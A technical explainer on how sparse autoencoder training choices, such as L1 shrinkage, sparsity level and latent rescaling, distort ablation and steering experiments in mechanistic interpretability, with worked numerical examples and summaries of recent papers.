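# How regularization choices in interpretability tools distort downstream interventions

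## The tools, the interventions and what can be distorted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. Researchers train auxiliary tools on a network's internal activity to find directions that correspond to concepts, such as a language, a gender or a kind of object. They then edit the network along those directions to change its behavior or to test whether it relies on the concept. Training such a tool involves regularization, a penalty or constraint that favors some solutions, usually simpler ones, over others that fit the data about as well. The choice of regularization may change the result of the edit, even though it doesn't change the network under study.

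Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran such edits on vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a grid of vectors. Li trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of one encoder. An SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of several thousand. The SAEs shared a design and training images, and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Li paired each direction in one dictionary with a counterpart in another, matching them to point in directions as similar as possible. Li then removed one direction's contribution to the vectors, ran the remaining layers, recorded how the output changed, and did the same with the counterpart. If both directions stood for the same concept, the two removals should have had the same effect. They did for some pairs but not for others, including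 some whose directions were quite close.

A researcher with only one of those SAEs would not have known this, and might well have reported the change as a fact about the network. Li's SAEs also differed far less than most that researchers compare. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that public collections vary dictionary size, sparsity and random seed together.

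### Features and latents

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, the activation vector x. Attention modules move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this additive structure as one reason transformers suit mechanistic analysis. The same structure makes them easy to edit, because a researcher can add a vector at any layer and let the later layers run on the sum.

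The individual numbers in x are hard to interpret because one number often rises for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and how far x extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than x has numbers by letting their directions overlap.

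For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could represent three features in it, using directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −½, and discarding negative readings recovers the right answer. When all three are active with equal strength, they cancel out. The scheme therefore depends on few features being active at once, and a tool for undoing it has to favor sparse explanations.

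Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues collect counterexamples to the claim that all representations are linear, including features that spread across several interacting subspaces. They also cite evidence that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network has more neurons than it needs. SAEs and linear probes still assume that features are directions.

An SAE can learn a direction that the network doesn't use. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on and "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned, which may or may not encode such a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent more exactly, as one encoder vector together with one decoder vector. Much of the literature, including Li's paper, uses "feature" for both. This is somewhat misleading, because "we ablated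 the gender feature" sounds like a statement about the model when it may only be true of the SAE. Barez and colleagues expect a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to affect the model's behavior. Observing when a latent is active can support only the claim about prediction, so researchers intervene to test the effect on behavior.

### How an SAE turns an activation into a sum

For each latent i, the encoder has a vector wᵢ and a bias βᵢ, from which it computes the latent's activation, a single number that is never negative:

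zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ)

Here b is an offset that all latents share, the dot product measures how well x − b lines up with wᵢ, and the function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder has one direction dᵢ per latent. It scales each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these vectors and biases to minimize a cost, on average over a large sample of activations:

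‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one token, low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training cannot minimize this count directly because it is not differentiable. The L1 penalty is used as a substitute, but it also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. Other designs change the nonlinearity instead. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token. In every design, the reconstruction misses some part of x, and this remainder, x − x̂, is the error term.

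A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input. A probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations to detect a single chosen property. It consists of one direction and an offset, with no dictionary.

### Edits to an activation

An intervention replaces x with an edited vector x′ and runs the rest of the model on the result. With an SAE, the researcher changes some activations from zᵢ to zᵢ′ and passes only the difference on to the model:

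x′ = x + Σᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recommends this form because it leaves the error term in place. Steering and ablation with a single latent both take this form. The table also includes directional ablation, which needs no SAE and works equally well with a probe's direction.

| Intervention | Edited activation x′ | Size of the edit |
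|---|---|---|
| Steering by addition, at strength α | x + αdᵢ | The same on every token |
| Steering to a set value s | x + (s − zᵢ)dᵢ | Depends on the latent's activation |
| Zero-ablation | x − zᵢdᵢ | Zero wherever the latent is inactive |
| Mean-ablation, with average activation mᵢ | x + (mᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ | Depends on the latent's activation |
| Directional ablation, with unit vector u | x − (x · u)u | Depends on x alone |

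These interventions are different experiments even when they use the same direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) makes this point about addition, directional ablation and replacement with an observed value. Suppose a latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has activation 6, and the rest of x adds 3 along that direction. Zero-ablation subtracts 6 and leaves the 3, while directional ablation subtracts all 9.

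Guo, Li and Chen (2026) zero-ablate one latent on a single prompt in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. The language model Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Subtracting the latent's share of x at every token after the first raises this probability to 0.403. The choice of tokens is part of the intervention. Li subtracts at every token of an image, whereas Noël edits a language model at a single token each time.

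Ablation also has practical uses, such as trying to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting gender. They then zeroed SAE latents related to gender and checked whether the probe got better at recognizing the profession in a balanced set of biographies.

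A circuit claim says more than that one edit had one effect. It describes a graph: certain latents are its nodes, influence passes between them along its edges, and together they produce some behavior. For transcoders, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, derive the direct effect of latent i in one layer on latent j in a later layer, at the same token:

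zᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ)

The activation zᵢ changes with the input. The dot product depends only on the learned weights and measures how closely the direction latent i adds aligns with the direction latent j responds to. Researchers can test the nodes of such a graph by ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts SAEs into the model's computation, holds the error terms fixed and sets the activations of chosen latents to zero.

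### Why an activation has no fixed scale

Take the latent with activation 6 and a decoder direction of length 1, then halve its encoder vector and bias and double its decoder direction. The activation is now 3 and the direction has length 2. Their product has not changed, so the reconstruction is the same on every token, and so is the effect of zero-ablation. For any positive number c,

zᵢdᵢ = (zᵢ/c)(cdᵢ)

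The product zᵢdᵢ is the latent's contribution, the only one of these quantities whose size does not depend on an arbitrary convention. Someone who reports the activation as the strength of a concept gets 6 from one version of this SAE and 3 from the other. The discrepancy is larger in steering, even if both experimenters write "latent set to 10" in their methods sections. Setting the latent to 10 adds a vector of length 4 in the original version, since (10 − 6) × 1 = 4, and one of length 14 in the rescaled version, since (10 − 3) × 2 = 14.

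The L1 penalty makes this freedom a problem because it depends on the size of the activations but not on the length of the decoder directions. An SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, without becoming any sparser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore follow standard practice and fix the length of every decoder direction at 1.

That fixes the convention within one SAE but does not make coefficients comparable across SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a coefficient of 1 need not be an equal intervention in two dictionaries, and they ask researchers to record how each SAE centers and normalizes its input. Li's SAEs, for example, receive activations divided by their typical size σ, so the contribution to the model's own activation is σzᵢdᵢ. Whether rescaling is harmless also depends on the nonlinearity. In a JumpReLU SAE,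 the threshold has to shrink along with the encoder. In a TopK SAE, the same factor has to apply to every latent, since rescaling just one could change which activations are among the k largest.

Li uses the ambiguity to check the method, requiring ablations to have the same effects in a copy of an SAE with rescaled latents as in the original. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction before using it. The circuit edge strength zᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ) is only partly protected from rescaling. It includes the whole contribution of the earlier latent, i, so rescaling that latent does not change it, but rescaling latent j changes wⱼ and therefore the edge strength. The weight dᵢ · wⱼ alone changes when either latent is rescaled.

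### What a training choice can distort

Even when researchers compare contributions, a training choice can distort the size of an activation, the direction of a latent, the inputs on which the latent is active, and the path by which one latent supposedly causes another.

Li gives a formula that separates size, direction and inputs. Take a latent and its counterpart in another SAE, both with decoder directions of length 1, and compare their contributions over many tokens. The squared difference, as a fraction of the squared size of the original latent's contributions, is

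1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here r is the overall size of the counterpart's activations relative to the original's, c is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions, and ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations across tokens. ρ equals 1 when the activations are proportional and 0 when the two latents are never active on the same token. If all three quantities equal 1, the difference is zero. If the counterpart is never active, r is 0 and the difference is 1. If the counterpart has exactly the right direction and overall size but ρ is ½, the difference is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so subtracting this counterpart misses the target by as much as subtracting nothing. Since c and ρ enter the formula in the same way, a comparison needs to check the activations across tokens as well as the direction.

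An error in the size of a latent's activation affects only some interventions. If the activation is two thirds of the feature's real strength, zero-ablation leaves a third of the feature in the model, but steering by addition is unaffected because it doesn't use the activation. An error in the latent's direction affects both interventions. When two features often occur together and one latent ends up covering both, any edit along that latent changes both features.

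Errors in the set of inputs that activate a latent are harder to notice, because the latent can look right wherever it is active. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with "s" that fails to activate on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. Zero-ablating the general latent therefore has no effect on "short". The set of inputs also affects where researchers measure an ablation. They commonly measure it at the token where the latent's activation is highest, but Noël shows that this token often differs between two SAEs for the same model, even for latents with nearly identical directions.

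Li's formula cannot detect an error in the path, because it compares contributions at a single layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which an edit succeeds by the wrong route. An activation has three numbers, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. The first number also differs between the inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the output but is zero on both inputs. Suppose a tool has learned a direction that combines the first and second numbers equally, and a researcher copies A's component along that direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. But the edit changed the output through the second number, and the third, which accounts for the difference in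 the unedited model, is still zero.

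## Reading activation strengths that a penalty has shrunk

An L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly features are present. Training can lower the loss by reconstructing x more accurately or by making the activations smaller, so the loss is lowest when an activation is somewhat below the feature's real strength. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, or feature suppression. The error carries over to every edit whose size depends on the activation, including zero-ablation.

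### How much the penalty subtracts

Suppose x contains a single feature, so that x = ad, where a is the feature's strength and d is a direction of length 1. Suppose also that the SAE has already learned d, so only the activation z is left to choose. The training cost is then

‖ad − zd‖² + λz = (a − z)² + λz

The slope of this cost is λ − 2(a − z), which reaches zero at

z = a − λ/2

If a is smaller than λ/2, this value is negative. Activations cannot be negative, so the best choice in that case is 0. This rule is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.4, it subtracts 0.2 from every strength that is large enough:

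| True strength a | Activation z | Left after zero-ablation | Share of the feature left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

In the middle row, an accurate activation of 1 would have no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.4. Lowering it to 0.8 adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.08 of penalty. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak features lose the largest share. This also distorts comparisons between features: the first feature is five times as strong as the second, but its activation is six times as large.

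Zero-ablation subtracts zd and leaves (a − z)d. At a = 1, a fifth of the feature remains, because the part the penalty removed from z is in the error term, which the usual form of the edit preserves. If later layers respond in proportion to the feature, the ablation produces only 80% of the change that removing the whole feature would. A researcher could easily take the missing 20% as evidence that the model also represents the concept somewhere else. At a = 0.2, the ablation does nothing, even though the feature is present. Setting the latent to a chosen value overshoots by the same 0.2, which matters less when the value is large.

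### Where trained SAEs depart from the formula

The formula assumes that only one feature is active. If two are active and the cosine between their directions is c, the penalty lowers each one's best activation by λ/(2(1 + c)), provided both stay above zero. With λ = 0.4, that is about 0.13 when c is ½ and 0.4 when c is −½. How much the penalty shrinks one latent therefore depends on which others are active on the same token.

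The formula also assumes that the encoder finds the best activation for every input. Doing this exactly, called sparse coding, means solving a separate optimization problem for each x. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that an SAE's encoder amounts to a single step of an iterative method for that problem, with learned weights that reduce the approximation error.

The ReLU can add to the underestimate. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose value before the ReLU is high when the feature is present but sometimes positive when it is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias removes the false activations but also lowers all the true ones.

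Measurements from 2024 on Pythia-70m, a small language model, support part of the formula. The SAEs had an L1 weight of 0.002, and their training loss averaged the squared error over the 512 numbers in x instead of summing it. Averaging makes the error term 512 times smaller relative to the penalty, so the formula predicts that each activation shrinks by 512 × 0.002/2, or about 0.5. A value of λ from a methods section is hard to interpret without knowing whether the error was averaged or summed. Fine-tuning then adjusted the decoder and a scale factor for each latent, without any penalty. If the formula were right, weak latents would need larger factors, and the factors wouldn't depend on how often a latent was active.

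In layer 5, weak latents did get larger factors (the correlation between a latent's factor and the log of its average strength was −0.71). The absolute increase in activation was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08), which fits a constant subtraction. But the factor also correlated with the log of the latent's frequency (0.79), which the formula does not predict. Interference may explain some of this, because a rare latent's activations probably contain relatively more false activity from neighboring features, and the scale factor that minimizes squared error is smaller when activations are noisy.

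This fine-tuning had a modest effect, lowering squared error by 9%. Running the language model on an SAE's reconstructions raises its perplexity, and the fine-tuning reversed 24% of that increase. Learning only scale factors, with the decoder directions unchanged, lowered squared error by 6% and reversed 16% of the perplexity increase. The fine-tuning that produced the larger gains also changed the decoder directions slightly, with an average cosine of 0.983 between old and new, so edits made with the repaired SAE have slightly different directions too. The encoder had to stay frozen because fine-tuning it made far more latents active.

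A single scale factor also can't undo a constant subtraction across activations of different sizes. For the activations 4.8 and 0.8 above, the best factor is about 1.05, which gives 5.03 and 0.84. The strong activation is now nearly right, but the weak one is still 16% too low.

### Refitting the active latents

A more direct check allows a different correction on every input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to measure shrinkage in SAEs, adapting a procedure that had already appeared several times in work on sparse estimation. It has four steps:

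1. Run the encoder on a set of activation vectors and record which latents are active on each one. Call this set S.
2. Freeze S and the decoder.
3. For each x, find the activations zᵢ ≥ 0 that minimize ‖x − b − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖², where the sum covers only the latents in S and there is no penalty.
4. Compare the new activations with those from the encoder.

If a penalty has shrunk the activations, refitting them raises their average. In the one-feature example, the refit turns 4.8 into 5 and 0.8 into 1. If the encoder's errors are unsystematic, the refit raises some activations and lowers others, so the average barely changes.

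Gao and colleagues found that refitting tended to raise activations in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs. Refitting improved both designs' reconstructions and the language model's predictions when the model ran on them. The refitted ReLU SAEs still closed only part of the gap to TopK.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that squeezes 32 features into 8 numbers. The network represents 22 of the features well and drops the rest. Bal trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE on it, each with 128 latents, and compared them at settings where about four latents were active per input. On 5,000 held-out activation vectors, the refit gave these results:

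| SAE | L0 | Change in average active strength | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The change in average strength is the evidence for shrinkage. The L1 SAE's activations were roughly 82% of their refitted values, so a typical zero-ablation using them would leave almost a fifth of the refitted strength in place. The reduction in error is weaker evidence, because it is also large for the TopK SAE, which had no penalty to undo. Refitting adjusts four numbers to match an activation of only eight, which gives it a lot of freedom to correct unsystematic errors too. Bal presents the toy results as calibration for an easy case, and there is no particular reason to expect 22.5% in a language model.

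Bal warns that the bias affects any method that ranks features by strength, compares strengths across inputs or sets off an alarm above some level. For instance, with λ = 0.4, an alarm set at an activation of 1 would miss every feature with a true strength between 1 and 1.2.

Refitted values are better estimates of the true strengths, but they aren't exact. If the penalty has set a latent to zero, that latent isn't in S, so the refit leaves it at zero and may add part of its contribution to latents with similar directions. Suppose x contains one feature at strength 1 and another at strength 0.2, with a cosine of ½ between their directions, and only the first latent is active. The refit sets that latent to 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 1.1. Ablating with this value would remove slightly too much of the first feature.

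### Separating detection from strength

Refitting repairs the activations of a finished SAE. Gated SAEs are an attempt to prevent the problem during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start from the observation that an ordinary encoder uses one number for two jobs. Whether the number is above zero determines if the latent is active, and its size determines how much of the direction enters the reconstruction. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each latent from the same encoder vector:

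gᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ

hᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ wᵢ · (x − b) + β′ᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a learned positive scale and β′ᵢ is a second bias. The latent's activation is hᵢ if gᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of gᵢ, so lowering hᵢ does not reduce the penalty.

gᵢ only switches the latent on or off, and this switch provides no gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a third loss term, the error of a second reconstruction that uses the positive part of gᵢ as the activation. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalized values cannot influence the dictionary. Performance fell when they unfroze the decoder. The extra reconstruction means each training step takes about 50% more compute.

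In the one-feature example, the gate minimizes the same cost as an ordinary L1 SAE, (a − g)² + λg. Its value shrinks in the same way, but only whether it is above zero matters. With λ = 0.4, a Gated SAE could therefore recover the activations of 5 and 1 correctly, but it would still fail to detect the feature at 0.2.

To compare shrinkage between SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define a measure γ, the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimize their average squared error:

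γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

E is the average over many activation vectors. A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and a γ below 1 means shrinkage. If a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of ½, as happens at λ = 1, then γ = ¼ ÷ ½ = ½.

Comparing the lengths of x̂ and x is simpler but overstates the shrinkage, because even an unbiased SAE leaves out part of x and so produces reconstructions that are shorter on average. If the squared error is 19% of the squared length of x, unbiased reconstructions have 81% of the squared length, or about 90% of the length. In the Pythia-70m experiment, reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original length in all but the last layer, and some of that shortfall would probably have occurred without a penalty.

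Sam Marks pointed out an error in how the first version of the Gated SAE paper derived γ. For the example with an activation of ½, the original formula gives 0.58 instead of 0.5. The original and corrected formulas agree when there is no shrinkage, and the corrected results led to the same conclusion. On a one-layer language model, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs and below 1 for ordinary SAEs, where it fell further as λ increased. The result also held on the larger Pythia-2.8B.

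A γ near 1 doesn't guarantee accurate activations for every latent, because strong activations dominate both averages. If the three strengths in the first table were equally common, γ would be about 0.95, even though one feature has lost a fifth of its strength and another has disappeared.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested how much of the Gated SAE's advantage came from fixing shrinkage. They took an ordinary L1 SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. Removing the shrinkage this way accounted for only a small part of the improvement. They attribute the rest to the Gated SAE's better directions. This result is more worrying for ablations, because it suggests that an L1 SAE with corrected activations can subtract the right amount along a worse direction.

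### Penalties that ignore strength

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty and are trained only to minimize reconstruction error, so training doesn't favor smaller activations. One drawback, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that every token gets exactly k latents, even if fewer would be enough. Another is that latents that stop making the top k also stop learning. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of latents ended up dead without countermeasures. With them, only 7% did, even in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

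A JumpReLU SAE can use a penalty on the number of active latents. In the one-feature example, an active latent then adds λ to the loss whatever its size, so its best activation is a. Leaving it inactive adds a² instead. Activating the latent therefore lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ, which for λ = 0.4 means a strength above 0.63. This cutoff is not directly comparable with 0.2, because a weight of 0.4 on a count isn't equivalent to the same weight on a sum of activations. Strong features keep their full strength and weak ones disappear, which makes the choice of threshold more important. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the penalty to adjust only the thresholds and train all the other parameters only to reduce reconstruction error.

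A JumpReLU SAE that Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025 departs from this recipe. It penalizes tanh(czᵢ‖dᵢ‖), where c is a constant, and lets the penalty adjust all parameters. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so shrinking a large contribution lowers the penalty much less than shrinking a small one by the same amount.

Conversely, a ReLU SAE may have been trained with a better penalty than L1. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes p-annealing, which replaces each zᵢ in the penalty with zᵢᵖ and gradually lowers p toward zero, so that the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. The finished SAE has the same architecture as an ordinary ReLU SAE. But on Pythia-160M, p-annealing by itself left about 27% of latents permanently inactive, and it does not address misalignment between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Since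 researchers can't tell which penalty was used from the architecture's name, those who want to use activation strengths need to look up the training loss or run the refit test.

The refit can also be part of training. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) solves the L1 problem for each input with an iterative algorithm, then refits the active latents without the penalty before updating the decoder, so the decoder is never trained on shrunken activations. As in the test, though, refitting cannot bring back a latent that the L1 step set to zero.

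### What current dictionaries use

Two large public collections have moved away from L1. One is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which provides JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its main penalty grows with the square of the gap between the number of active latents and a target, and a second penalty discourages latents that are active too often. Both depend on how often latents are active, not how strongly. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of the SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. In those SAEs, a refit could change the average activation strength for reasons unrelated to sparsity, because minimizing reconstruction error was no longer the only goal.

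*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team, provides TopK SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs keep 50 or 100 latents active per token, and they should not have L1 shrinkage either.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still includes ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty among the four designs it compares. Many earlier results also depend on L1 training, including the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. The strength of an edge in such a circuit, zᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ), is proportional to the earlier latent's activation, so if the penalty shrinks an activation from 1 to 0.8, the edge looks 20% weaker than it is.

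## Setting the sparsity level

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs can avoid shrinkage, but researchers still have to decide how many latents should be active. In a TopK SAE, this number is k. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so k becomes an average and some tokens get more latents than others. In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, researchers set the weight of the sparsity penalty, and training determines L0, the average number of active latents per token. In all of these designs, L0 also affects the directions the latents learn.

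### The trade-off against reconstruction

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice. Papers on new SAE designs plot reconstruction error against L0, and researchers prefer the design with the lower curve. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* identifies two assumptions behind these plots. One is that lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. The other is that any reasonably small L0 is valid because lowering it only leaves more of x out of the reconstruction and doesn't change the dictionary.

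In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested both assumptions on artificial activations built from known features. Their first toy model has five features with perpendicular directions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features active per input, is 2. One feature, f₀, tends to occur together with each of the other four (correlation 0.4), which are uncorrelated with one another.

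An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a positive component of f₀, but no component of one another. With a negative correlation, they gained a negative component of f₀ instead, and with no correlation there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

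The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. The blog post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, which describes an earlier version of the experiment, suggests that when too many latents are active, several different dictionaries reconstruct x equally well, so training does not favor the correct one.

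Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE they trained at that L0. The trained SAE had lower error than the correct one whenever L0 was below 11. A researcher choosing between the two from a sparsity-reconstruction plot would therefore reject the correct SAE.

Training an SAE with too low an L0 can cause damage that remains after L0 is corrected. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended up with the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. A training schedule should therefore start above the final L0 and decrease to it.

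### Why latents absorb other features

Suppose f₁ is active alone on 40% of inputs, f₁ and f₀ are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Both have strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If that latent points along f₁, the reconstruction is perfect when f₁ is alone but misses f₀ when both are present. The average squared error is 0.4. If the latent points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₀, rescaled to length 1, the error is 0.31 when f₁ is alone and 0.08 when both are present, for an average of only 0.15. Squared error favors being slightly wrong on many inputs over being very wrong on a few. (A second latent along f₁ + f₀ would remove the error completely, but it would be a mixture too.)

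Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens in general for SAEs without biases whose encoder and decoder use the same vectors. Their first theorem shows that when two perpendicular features sometimes occur together and the SAE is limited to one active latent, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the two features. Their second theorem covers any number of features. If some inputs have more active features than the number of latents the SAE can activate at once, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, because tilting one latent slightly toward an omitted feature lowers the error. This explains why training moved away from the correct dictionary in the five-feature model.

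The condition in the second theorem applies to each input rather than to the average, so a TopK SAE with k equal to the true L0 still has too few active latents on inputs with more features than usual. BatchTopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in most of their experiments, reduces this problem by letting the number of active latents vary between inputs.

The proof establishes only positive mixing, because the benefit of tilting a latent is proportional to the product of two feature strengths, which is never negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assert the negative case in a remark without deriving it. The theorem also predicts mixing between uncorrelated features that sometimes occur together, but they did not observe this mixing. The offset b, which trained SAEs have and the theorem omits, probably explains both discrepancies.

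Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied a simple case in which the offset matters. Their SAE had a single latent, which mainly tracked f₁, and no latent for a second feature, here f₀. The offset can supply the average strength of f₀ on inputs without f₁, and the latent can then add a correction when f₁ is present. If both features have strength 1 and the latent's activation is 1 whenever f₁ is present, the best values are:

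| f₀ active when f₁ is present | f₀ active when f₁ is absent | f₀ in the offset | f₀ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs showed the same pattern of signs. In the middle case, a strong L1 penalty prevented the mixing, because a positive component of f₀ makes the latent active more often, which increases the penalty. It did not prevent mixing in the bottom case, where the negative component does not increase the penalty.

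### Edits along a mixed direction

Suppose a latent that a researcher has labeled as f₁ actually points along f₁ + 0.3f₀. Rescaled to length 1, its decoder direction is

d = 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₀

Steering with strength 10 adds 9.6 of f₁ and 2.9 of f₀. The usual checks may not reveal the f₀ component. The inputs that activate the latent most strongly will mostly contain f₁, and the cosine of 0.96 between d and f₁ would pass as a very good match. But if the output is ten times as sensitive to f₀ as to f₁, f₀ causes three quarters of the change. The effect could still grow steadily with strength and appear in only one behavior, and the researcher would wrongly credit it to f₁.

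Ablation is messier because the latent's activation depends on both features too. If the encoder vector is also d and there are no biases, zero-ablation has these effects:

| Before: f₁, f₀ | After: f₁ | After: f₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| 1, 1 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| 0, 1 | −0.28 | 0.92 |

In the top row, f₀ is absent, and the ablation introduces a negative amount of it. In the middle row, the ablation removes about a third of f₀ and more than all of f₁. If the model's behavior then changes, the researcher can't tell from the ablation alone which feature was responsible. The bottom row applies only if f₀ alone is enough to activate the latent, which a threshold could prevent.

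Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the negative of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept. Steering with a mixture can also combine features that never occur together in the model's training data, such as those for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish on the same token. They suspect this is part of why SAE steering has often been disappointing, but they did not run steering experiments.

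Some independent evidence suggests that overlapping directions matter for steering. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 latents in each of four language models and recorded how much other latents changed in a later layer. Duan could partly predict these side effects from statistics computed beforehand, including how close a latent's decoder direction was to others and which latents were active together. This closeness was the leading predictor only in GPT-2-small, however, and all the predictions were weaker in Gemma-2-2B. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that latents with many close neighbors need less steering strength to produce a behavior when those neighbors also promote it. Such latents therefore look efficient for steering, even though part of the effect comes from their neighbors. Duan used existing SAEs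 and did not vary L0, so that study doesn't show that a low L0 caused the overlap.

### Decoder similarity as a diagnostic

In a language model, nobody knows the correct features, so researchers need a sign of mixing that they can compute from the SAE alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all i < j

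If one latent points along f₁ + 0.3f₀ and another along f₂ + 0.3f₀, the cosine between them is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. It would be 0 if each latent contained only its own feature. Their third theorem generalizes this example. When the true features are perpendicular, mixing one extra feature into two or more latents always raises c_dec. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when they squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap.

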